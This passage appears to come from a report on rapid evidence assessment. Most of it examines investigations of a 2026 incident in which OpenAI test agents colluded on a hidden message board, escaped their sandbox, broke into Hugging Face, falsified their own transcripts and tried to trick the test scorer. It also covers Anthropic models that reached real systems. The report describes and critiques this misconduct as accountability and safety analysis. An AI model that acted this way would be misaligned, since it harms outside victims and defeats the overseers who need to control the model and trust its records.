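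Other experiments have cast doubt on the method's assumptions. When 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets weighed evidence without the method, about two thirds considered the evidence on both sides. In another experiment, participants who saw the usual table were no better at avoiding confirmation bias than those who read plain text. Participants did better when the table listed the hypotheses down the side and the evidence across the top.

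Participants in these experiments received a complete list of hypotheses. Real investigators have to think of the possibilities themselves, as the MH17 police team did, and the method may help mainly by making them write several down. A group short of time could list the hypotheses and skip the scoring.

### Critics, confidence levels and corrections

A group can also appoint one of its members to attack its draft. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that people who really disagree provoke better thinking than people told to argue the other side. The Surgisphere critics really disagreed, and they were outside both the journal and the study team. An appointed critic works from the group's own data, and so can find faults in its reasoning but may share its blind spots. A group would probably learn more by sending its draft to someone with a different source of data, and by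 printing any remaining dissent, which Independent SAGE refused to do.

A stated confidence level helps readers only if it is realistic. Recchia and colleagues asked experts for ranges with a 75 percent chance of containing the truth. On the four questions, only 36, 40, 42 and 57 percent of the experts' ranges contained it, compared with 8 to 20 percent of the public's. Readers would therefore be wise to widen the range given by an expert with no tested record.

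The stated range may also cover only part of the uncertainty. Steve Wereley's 20 percent margin on his first Gulf estimate covered his measurement of the plume but not the unknown share of gas in it, which was a much larger source of error. A rapid assessment should therefore include the assumption most likely to be wrong as well as a margin. Numbers are still better than words such as "likely" because later readers can score them for accuracy, provided the group also states the conditions its forecast assumes. Those conditions were missing from the July 2021 forecasts of 100,000 cases a day.

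Dated versions show what a group knew and when. The Surgisphere critics posted their letter on Zenodo, a public archive that dates each version, so anyone can check that they had raised the alarm by 28 May. The *Lancet* also published its correction openly, but the correction kept the study's conclusions and may have wrongly reassured readers.

Publishing successive versions with visible corrections makes errors easier to trace, but no experiment shows that it makes assessments more accurate. Many people who saw the first version will also never see the corrected one. Reddit apologised to the Tripathi family, but only after they had received the phone calls.

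### Deciding when to publish

Waiting can also do harm. When infections double every three days, as they seemed to in the UK in mid-March 2020, they grow about fivefold in a week, so advice to act loses much of its value if it arrives a week late. Bellingcat had to save the soldiers' photographs quickly when it traced the launcher that shot down MH17, but it could take longer over its conclusions because the passengers were already dead.

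A simple calculation makes the choice clearer. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the harm from publishing it if it is false, and W the harm from waiting if it is true. Publishing is better when pW is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F/(F + W)

Wrongly advising people to wear masks does little harm. If waiting does four times as much harm as being wrong, the threshold for publishing is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, so DELVE could reasonably publish on evidence that some scientists thought weak. Naming an innocent person as a bomber does much more harm. If it is 99 times as bad as a short delay in naming the right person, the threshold is 99 percent, but someone picked out from 10,000 people by the face check described above has a 1 percent chance of being guilty.

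The numbers for F and W are rough judgements, and people will disagree about them. W also depends on how soon better evidence will arrive and whether anyone will act on the claim. If a decisive test result is due tomorrow, waiting delays the decision by only a day. In the Surgisphere case, the WHO's safety board soon had better evidence because it could review the deaths in its own trial, and it found no reason to change the trial. Pausing recruitment during the review was defensible, because the pause was reversible and, if the drug was killing patients, continuing to recruit would have put more at risk. But the pause still had a downside, and Buddha Basnyat, who ran a clinical research unit in Nepal and signed the open letter, expected the episode to harm trials around the world, especially in poorer countries.

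A group can often publish only part of what it has, as Bellingcat did when it gave the soldiers' names to investigators but not to the public. Reddit users could likewise have sent Tripathi's name to the FBI instead of posting it, and the FBI could have checked it with little harm to his family. The FBI would have received many false names, but far fewer people would have known about them.

Groups may set the threshold for publishing too low if they decide it alone. Their members get the credit when they are first and right, while the harm from a mistake mostly falls on others, such as the Tripathi family or patients who might have joined a trial.

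## What happened when outsiders investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident?

The three outside researchers who investigated why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face had better evidence than most ad hoc groups because they could read the agents' transcripts. But OpenAI chose which dates they could study and could remove material from their report.

### The incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of test problems called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, cut off from the open internet, but some found a way to leave messages for each other on one of OpenAI's internal systems. They then reached the internet, found exposed login details there, and used them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and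 datasets.

According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI reports that the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

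### What OpenAI and the investigators agreed

The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits.

They agreed to answer seven questions, which covered:

- the models involved
- the instructions the agents had received
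- the sequence of events
- the agents' reasoning
- whether the agents had concealed what they did
- whether they had worked together
- whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI requested the last of the seven questions. It was a fair question, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited in the way the test requires, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But none of the seven concerned the decisions of OpenAI's staff.

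OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later. METR lists many subjects that were out of scope:

- the agents' use of message boards since May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether they had attacked other targets, except as a step towards Hugging Face
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
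- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked
- whether the claims in OpenAI's own report were true

The day before the agreement, METR published an outline of what such an investigation could cover. Six of the seven questions resemble ones in that outline, but it also included the wider pattern, the potential for worse harm and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI reports that it had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. This may explain part of what happened, but the team could not investigate it.

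METR took no payment but accepted free credits to run OpenAI's models for its analysis, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) estimates that the computing for the attack would have cost between $150,000 and $1 million at consumer prices. Analysing the attack may therefore have cost about as much as carrying it out, and a volunteer group could not have paid for that.

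The team was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the published version. The team paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

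On the first page, the team states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard because it was meant to let readers know if OpenAI had made an important cut that the report could not describe. Readers still have to trust the team's judgement of what was important.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the team changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR acknowledges that the investigators knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating the redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims. This concern would mostly have made the report more favorable to OpenAI, so the findings that embarrass OpenAI deserve more trust than the report's lack of criticism.

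### Three visits and three drafts

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | Main weakness of the draft that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | The team could not tell how complete its data was |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The team relied heavily on AI to read them |

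Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. The team reassembled them into about 6,000 files and found about 63,000 separate messages.

The team received the full copy of the message board late on the last day of the first visit, so it said in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August it sent OpenAI a list of the data it would need to be sure of seeing everything relevant, and offered to continue with what it had if the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting the rest would take substantial extra time.

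OpenAI's staff had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. This is a good way to find agents that broke in, but it can miss agents that organised the work or supplied tools. On its second visit, the team began matching messages to the agents that wrote them and found that most of the relevant agents were probably missing. It reported this in its second draft on 7 August.

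Five days later, OpenAI confirmed the gap with its own larger check and offered a fuller set of transcripts. Publishing the second draft unchanged would have put the gap on record, which probably gave OpenAI a reason to close it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board, some of which the team already had. Outsiders can judge a simple rule like this much more easily than a selection based on a long list of clues.

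The new transcripts led the team to correct at least one serious misreading. The name PHASEONE appeared often in the messages, and the team had thought it meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit it learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. The earlier drafts had therefore missed one of the main organisers.

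The team also discovered, on its second-to-last day, that agents had tampered with the records of their own actions, according to Cotra in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to do one thing while doing another. This directly affected the investigation because the transcripts were its main evidence. All the false entries the team found were small, obvious tests. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out.

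The team published its final report on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI accepted responsibility. Waiting seems to have been the right decision, because the team's draft of 7 August left out the tampering and most of the agents involved. OpenAI had locked down the main model by the end of July, so the delay was less dangerous than if those agents had still been running. The delay may still have done some harm to other companies, because agents elsewhere had also built unauthorised message boards.

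### How much of the activity did the transcripts cover?

The team used its copy of the message board to check whether its transcripts covered all the relevant agents. If they did, the agent that wrote any given message should appear in the transcripts. The team therefore picked messages at random, excluding files, and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one.

On the second visit it picked 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face. It could trace only 3 of those 15 (20 percent) to a transcript, but the sample is small, so the true share could be quite different.

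The team traced 3 of the 15 messages in the sample, which gives an exact 95 percent binomial interval of about 4 to 48 percent for the true share. The lower limit is the share at which the team would have a 2.5 percent chance of tracing 3 or more of the 15, and the upper limit is the share at which it would have the same chance of tracing 3 or fewer. So even this small sample was enough to show that the team probably did not know who wrote at least half the messages about the attack.

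OpenAI then picked 2,000 messages at random, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 percent of those. The larger sample gives a much narrower interval, from about 20 to 30 percent.

| Check | Messages | Traced | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second visit, by the team | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) | 4–48% |
| Same messages, searched again by OpenAI | 15 about the attack | 6 (40%) | 16–68% |
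| Larger check by OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | 25% | 20–30% |
| Third visit, author identified | 100 on any subject | 99 (99%) | 95–100% |
| Third visit, exact action found | 100 on any subject | 93 (93%) | 86–97% |

When OpenAI searched the same transcripts more carefully for the writers of the original 15 messages, it found 6 of them. The team's search had missed half of the writers it could have found. A binomial interval does not account for this error, because it covers only chance in picking the sample, and both searches used the same messages. OpenAI's larger check also missed some writers, and METR says OpenAI put the share of activity covered at roughly 30 percent.

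On the third visit the team picked another 100 messages and had an AI agent search the larger set of transcripts. It found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and a likely author for another six. Only one remained untraced. (The detailed breakdown in METR's report adds up to 101, perhaps because one message that came from an agent's automatic script is counted twice.)

If the true share of traceable messages is p, the probability of tracing at least 99 out of 100 is

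p¹⁰⁰ + 100p⁹⁹(1 − p)

This equals 2.5 percent when p is about 0.945, so the interval runs from about 95 to almost 100 percent. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. The sample is consistent with that conclusion, but on its own it supports only a share of about 95 percent or more.

Some transcripts also stop early, and others lost part of their record when the agent's computing environment reset. METR therefore thinks the transcripts contain a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board, which fits the 93 exact matches. It separately estimated that 7.5 percent of activity was lost to resets, then lowered this to 3 or 4 percent. OpenAI removed the explanation for the change, so readers cannot judge it.

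More basically, the check could not cover messages missing from the team's copy of one message board, because the team picked messages only from that copy. If the board held only half of what the agents wrote to each other, the team could have traced 99 out of 100 messages from it and still known nothing about the other half.

The evidence that the board held nearly all of the agents' unauthorised communication is weaker than the evidence from the samples. OpenAI estimated that the copy contained at least 95 percent of such communication on the system that hosted it. METR thought this was about right but did not investigate it carefully. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services. The team searched its transcripts for these exchanges and concluded that they were a small minority. But it had most of those transcripts because the agents had used the main board, so an agent that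 used only another channel might be missing from both datasets.

Agents could also have deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. On 19 July, they gained a level of access that would probably have let them edit or delete entries. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages earlier, and thinks it unlikely that they changed the record much.

The check also measured the share of messages, not agents, so an agent that read the board and acted on it without writing anything would not affect the result, however much damage it did.

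### Using AI to investigate AI

The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process). They could not read them all, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many messages themselves, but the agents chose most of the transcript passages that the investigators read.

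The AI analysts made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts were also too ready to accept the agents' point of view. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-sounding description. The first AI analyst's account did not make clear that the agent was being malicious and deceptive. When the team asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

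The second opinion was worth little if both analysts ran on the same model, because they would tend to make the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that its analysts had lied, but says it was not confident it would have caught them if they had. LessWrong readers of the report asked whether METR could have used another company's models, such as Anthropic's Claude. That would have been a better check, although those models may share some biases with OpenAI's.

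The team also had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour. The results depended heavily on the definitions. The share of agents that showed a clear interest in tampering with their records was at least 20 percent under a strict definition and about 50 percent under an earlier, looser one. The search for successful tampering found 96 cases but missed one by the agent that had founded the message board, so 96 is a minimum. The team had also agreed to investigate how the agents organised themselves into teams, but ran out of time to read most of those results.

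The AI analysts' work was much easier to trust when the team could compare it with known answers. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the team estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. To test the method, the team hid one of these known times and estimated it from the others nearby. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, in a transcript with few known times. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes. The order of events is therefore among the best-supported parts of the report.

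METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. This finding rests largely on AI analysts' reading of the agents' written reasoning, and the team had no known answers about motives to check it against. METR's explanation is probably right, though, because the agents had little need to steal answers. Their messages show that within hours of setting up the board, two days before the attack, they had found a way to produce the answer to any task.

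### OpenAI's own report

METR had not seen OpenAI's technical report before the two reports came out, though OpenAI had drawn on METR's findings. OpenAI's report gives a simpler motive than METR's, saying the agents thought Hugging Face might have material, including solutions, that would help with their tasks. Some agents did want solutions, so the two accounts partly overlap. But journalists had generally reported the attack as an attempt to steal answers, and Platformer corrected its earlier coverage in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* after reading METR's report. Without that report, the simpler explanation might have gone unchallenged.

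The outside report also contained much more direct evidence of what the agents were doing than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the prompt it gave the agents.

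OpenAI's report is more useful on the weeks before and after the attack, which METR could not study. It shows that OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and some agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
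| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the system hosting the board |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
| 19 July | Agents gain wide control of part of OpenAI's research systems, and an alert starts the investigation that leads to Hugging Face |

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance in early July. It accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. A company has little reason to invent facts that make it look bad, so this timeline is fairly believable. But the timeline does not explain why staff made these decisions, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing its incident response separately. Leech and Fraser point out that neither report examines whether OpenAI was negligent.

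A third account, the technical report Hugging Face published in July, used evidence from the company's own systems and did not depend on OpenAI's cooperation. METR's transcripts matched Hugging Face's statement that it had cut off the attackers on 13 July. Hugging Face did not have the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI held.

### Was it a good precedent?

Most critics objected to OpenAI's terms, not the investigators' work. One LessWrong reader thought the team was far too small and objected that it could not experiment on the main model. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use that model either, because the company had locked it away after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026)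 reports that many commentators asked why the team had only six days on site, and why OpenAI had not stopped the tests when it first found a message board.

In September a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of the audit and limiting its data to one week. The agreed period was two and a half weeks, but nearly all of the transcripts did come from a single week. The letter also cited researchers' later discovery of nearly 20,000 posts as evidence that the operation was broader than OpenAI had admitted.

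OpenAI also cited the investigation when Representative Greg Casar wrote in August to ask for the agents' logs. It referred him to its own publications and to the METR and Redwood report. In a second letter, Representative Casar's office (2026) called this insufficient because OpenAI had still not released the logs. The investigators had read over a thousand transcripts, but the public had only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning.

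Legal researchers Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, objected that everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". This is true of everyone who had read the transcripts, but it overlooks Hugging Face's own investigation. Arnold and Llerena want a federal investigator with the power to demand evidence.

METR thinks the investigation set "an excellent precedent". No law required OpenAI to let outsiders investigate. It shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, let the investigators question nine of its researchers, raised the limits on how fast they could use its models, and twice invited them back when the data proved inadequate. It also let METR publish findings that made the incident look worse than OpenAI's own account did. One LessWrong reader who wanted a more thorough investigation still thought the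 result was much better than having only OpenAI's version.

Both sides have a point, because the case set separate precedents for access and scope. Future investigators can cite it when they ask another company for raw transcripts and a way to check that the set is complete. But that company can also cite it to justify choosing the dates and questions and keeping its own decisions out of the report.

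The narrow scope matters most for the week after 13 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's research systems. METR can't say whether agents managed to rewrite their records in that period, or what else they did with their access. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that the public evidence could not rule out that agents had set up hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI, though he doubted that they had.

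Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence like this within about six months. In a post labelled as her personal view, she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The joint report's main conclusions include no such estimate, and nobody can check the figure the way they can a count of messages. But her concern is about agents controlling an AI company's own systems, and the team was not allowed to investigate the part of the incident in which OpenAI's agents came closest to doing that.

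## How have other AI incidents been assessed from outside the companies?

METR could read OpenAI's transcripts only from the dates OpenAI chose, and OpenAI could cut material from the published report. Other outsiders have assessed AI incidents with less access and fewer conditions, using either published reports or traces that AI agents had left on public websites.

### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach

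The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to write annual reports on the opportunities and risks of AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They come from universities, companies, civil society and government, according to the panel's *Panel Members* page. The co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. On 21 September 2026, the panel published a brief about the attack on Hugging Face, two months after OpenAI accepted responsibility for it.

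According to the panel's summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel interpreted evidence that others had collected, so its agreement with METR does not independently confirm METR's findings.

The brief concludes that AI systems whose goals conflict with people's intentions can get better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do as they become more capable. It explains how training can produce such goals, for example through reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. It also warns that an AI failure can spread across companies and countries, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern.

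In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions that could lead to a loss of control had come together that summer: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, limit or stop an autonomous AI system.

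The panel reviewed how fields such as aviation and nuclear power manage danger. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it made no recommendations because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. This restraint makes it harder to accuse the panel of advocacy, as critics did with Independent SAGE. The press release was less restrained and declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude from one company's failure, even with the wider research behind it.

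The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. It promised to post any updates at the same address and list the earlier versions there.

### Misalignment or corporate failure?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the brief presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and harmful shortcuts were the logical result of giving them a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing the rules weakly. They object to wording such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which makes the software responsible. (Artifactory is the OpenAI storage system where the agents left messages.) They also think existing liability law gives governments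 enough reason to act without relying on a disputed theory about catastrophe.

Some of the facts support them. Many of the test's tasks could not be done as instructed, and OpenAI let the tests continue despite a security alert. But part of the disagreement is about what words mean. Many AI researchers would call an agent misaligned if it pursues a fixed goal through harmful shortcuts. A company can also be liable for running such an agent, just as the owner of a dangerous dog can be liable for a bite.

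The brief also attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment. It says courts hearing civil liability claims would have trouble deciding what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and who pays when losses are too large for one firm. The press release says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected.

The panel may have emphasised the agents partly because its most detailed independent source, METR's report, covered the agents' behaviour and very little of the company's. An assessor who relies on published reports is subject to their limits, including those set by the company under investigation.

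Tucker and colleagues also object to treating the agents' written reasoning as the product of a humanlike mind. The brief says words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also says that, for the group's benefit, agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward, which is a claim about motive. The criticism seems right about motives but weaker about actions, since nobody needs a theory of the agents' minds to see that they put false entries in their own records.

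They also ask why the panel chose this incident. One possible answer is that its co-chair, Bengio, had long worried about loss of control. He is also co-president of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. But in a May 2026 document from the Millennium Project, a research network that studies the future, Bengio complained that the panel's members were much more worried about current harms and inequality. He reported pushback against discussing loss of control as a plausible consequence of AI deception. The members therefore did not all start from the view that Tucker and colleagues criticise, and the Hugging Face attack may have changed some minds.

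The complaint about human responsibility predates the brief. In July, Salvaggio (2026) argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's preliminary report defined AI in a way that left out the people who build it. But Salvaggio approved of the report's statement that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions".

### The panel's funders

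Critics had questioned the panel's independence before it assessed any incident. Tech Policy Press reported in July that the panel's named funders were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. It criticized the preliminary report for not giving the amounts or explaining how the panel managed members' interests. It also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they do when they approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line. According to the September press release, the findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

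The rules on conflicts of interest are less clear. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, the resolution that founded the panel did not specify how it would adopt rules of procedure. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides such rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest. An AI panel without a plenary is more independent of governments, but it also lacks an obvious body to oversee its members' conflicts of interest.

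On 25 September the British news outlet Byline Times published Ahmed's (2026) investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the full headline, which names OpenAI and Anthropic, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, the only word quoted. The headline does not report that the UN accepted that these ties had influenced the brief.

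The reported ties make the criticism by Tucker and colleagues more serious, because someone with a stake in an AI company might prefer a brief that blames the technology over one that blames management. The ties do not show that the brief is wrong. Readers can check its account of the incident against METR's report and the companies' own, but they can't tell which arguments the members left out.

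### Tracing the agents from public evidence

In early September, a group of outside researchers called the Nightingale collective reported that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026). The agents had been trading answers on a timed test. This board was separate from the one METR had studied.

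The report set off a search for other sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found some within hours. He gave the researchers' data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names that OpenAI's agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. He belonged to an online group, Swarmchasers, which said it had traced likely activity by the agents to at least 14 websites.

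Bellingcat's volunteers used a similar method when they tracked a missile launcher by its markings. But some people and other companies' agents will use the same phrases, so the finds are more convincing when OpenAI confirms them.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reports Wiedermann-Moeller's most important find, which was evidence that OpenAI agents had taken over two users' accounts and used them to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. This activity began on 13 May, almost two months before the July attack. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were mapping the network or testing it for a way in, but they found no evidence that the agents got in. The story does not explain how he found the May activity, so he may not have used the search he described to Axios.

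OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the 13 May event, which was partly true. The Spanish-language article *El hackeo a Hugging Face por los agentes rebeldes de OpenAI* (Erard, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file it could not open, so it left a note asking other agents to upload the file. The next day, another agent in the same training experiment needed the file too. According to Reuters, OpenAI's report disclosed that an agent stole a Hugging Face user's login credential to get a biology-related file. But Erard found no mention in the report of the unusual files that were sent to Hugging Face's servers and made the activity look like a search for weaknesses.

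OpenAI did not dispute the new evidence in its statement to Reuters, and said it had privately told Hugging Face about the activity. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne said the behaviour matched the agents' known habits "to a tee". Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale collective agreed that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Von Arx's group had published the earlier wiki findings, so Hegel's opinion is more independent.

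Erard overstated the finding by describing the May activity as preparation for the July attack. Both OpenAI and the researchers had told Reuters that they found no evidence of a connection. Wiedermann-Moeller thought that catching the probing in May could have prevented the attack. Nobody can test that, but there is some reason to doubt it, because OpenAI's staff noticed other warning signs later in May and the tests still went ahead in July.

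METR could not have made this discovery, because the dates it had agreed with OpenAI did not include May. Outsiders without access also found things OpenAI had missed. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned that its AI was behind malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after the Nightingale collective found it.

A second group found detailed evidence of the July attack. Three people at the startup Parse learned on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they came across pieces of code that the agents had left at public web addresses. Two weeks later, they and five others published Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, with a dataset of more than 80,000 pieces. They reported that agents had ignored a warning that Hugging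 Face's data was sensitive, searched the company's internal messages and tried to delete traces of their work.

Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its evidence. It had known the agents used such web addresses but had not known about this list, which had stayed public for more than two months. The code contained login credentials, all of which Hugging Face had cancelled in July. At Hugging Face's request, the group removed usernames and details of the company's systems from the dataset. These removals protected the victim of the attack, whereas OpenAI had been able to remove material from a report about its own agents.

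The Swarm traces dataset lets anyone examine what the agents tried to do. METR's published report quotes little of the agents' reasoning, but reasoning is better evidence of motive than code, so neither source replaces the other. The group told OpenAI about its findings only the day before publishing them, so OpenAI had little chance to influence the report or point out mistakes.

### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

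Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

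Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything in the four cases. UK government testers reported another incident, which is not one of the four.

Tucker and colleagues see such disclosures as opportunistic, a way for companies to advertise how powerful their models are by admitting they cannot test them safely. That may be part of the motive, but the admission is embarrassing enough to be fairly believable, as is OpenAI's timeline of its missed warnings. The finding of no concealment deserves more scrutiny, because it favours Anthropic and depends on how hard the company looked. METR's team nearly missed the tampering by OpenAI's agents.

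In October 2026, METR published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

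Capabilities change quickly, so a conclusion that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe may not apply to the next model. METR agreed with Anthropic, but it described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that the public version withheld, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who saw only the public version could not have known this. METR could tell them that the withheld evidence was less favourable, which is more useful than its general assurance about OpenAI's cuts.

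### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public index of harms and near misses involving AI. Its editors collect news stories and official statements, group those about the same event into a numbered entry, and link to the originals. They do not investigate events themselves. By mid-September 2026 the entry numbers had reached 1697.

Its entry on the German wiki, incident 1668, links three published reports and gives the start date as 24 May 2026. It describes the companies' roles as "alleged" and records that OpenAI objected to calling the activity hacking. This wording helps readers because a database entry can make a disputed claim look settled.

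The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), an entry in another incident tracker, has an AI-generated summary that dates the start of the same events to May 2023, three years too early. People make such mistakes too, as when a September article in Fortune (2026) placed the July attack on Hugging Face in August. Databases can spread these errors by copying them, so the links to original reports are among the most useful parts of an entry.

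Counting entries to measure how fast incidents are increasing has two further problems. First, some entries are added years late. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader system to track his estranged wife, based on a local news report from October 2022. Second, the definition of an incident is very broad. Recent entries include the Kansas case, a medical note-taking program that falsely recorded a patient's drug use, and a knife attack that the attacker had used ChatGPT to plan. Only the note-taking case clearly involves an AI error.

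The UN panel warned that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. A shared index could help, but it can include only events that somebody has made public, so it will omit near misses that companies keep to themselves. The RubyGems activity could not have been listed as an OpenAI incident until outsiders had traced it.

### The assessments compared

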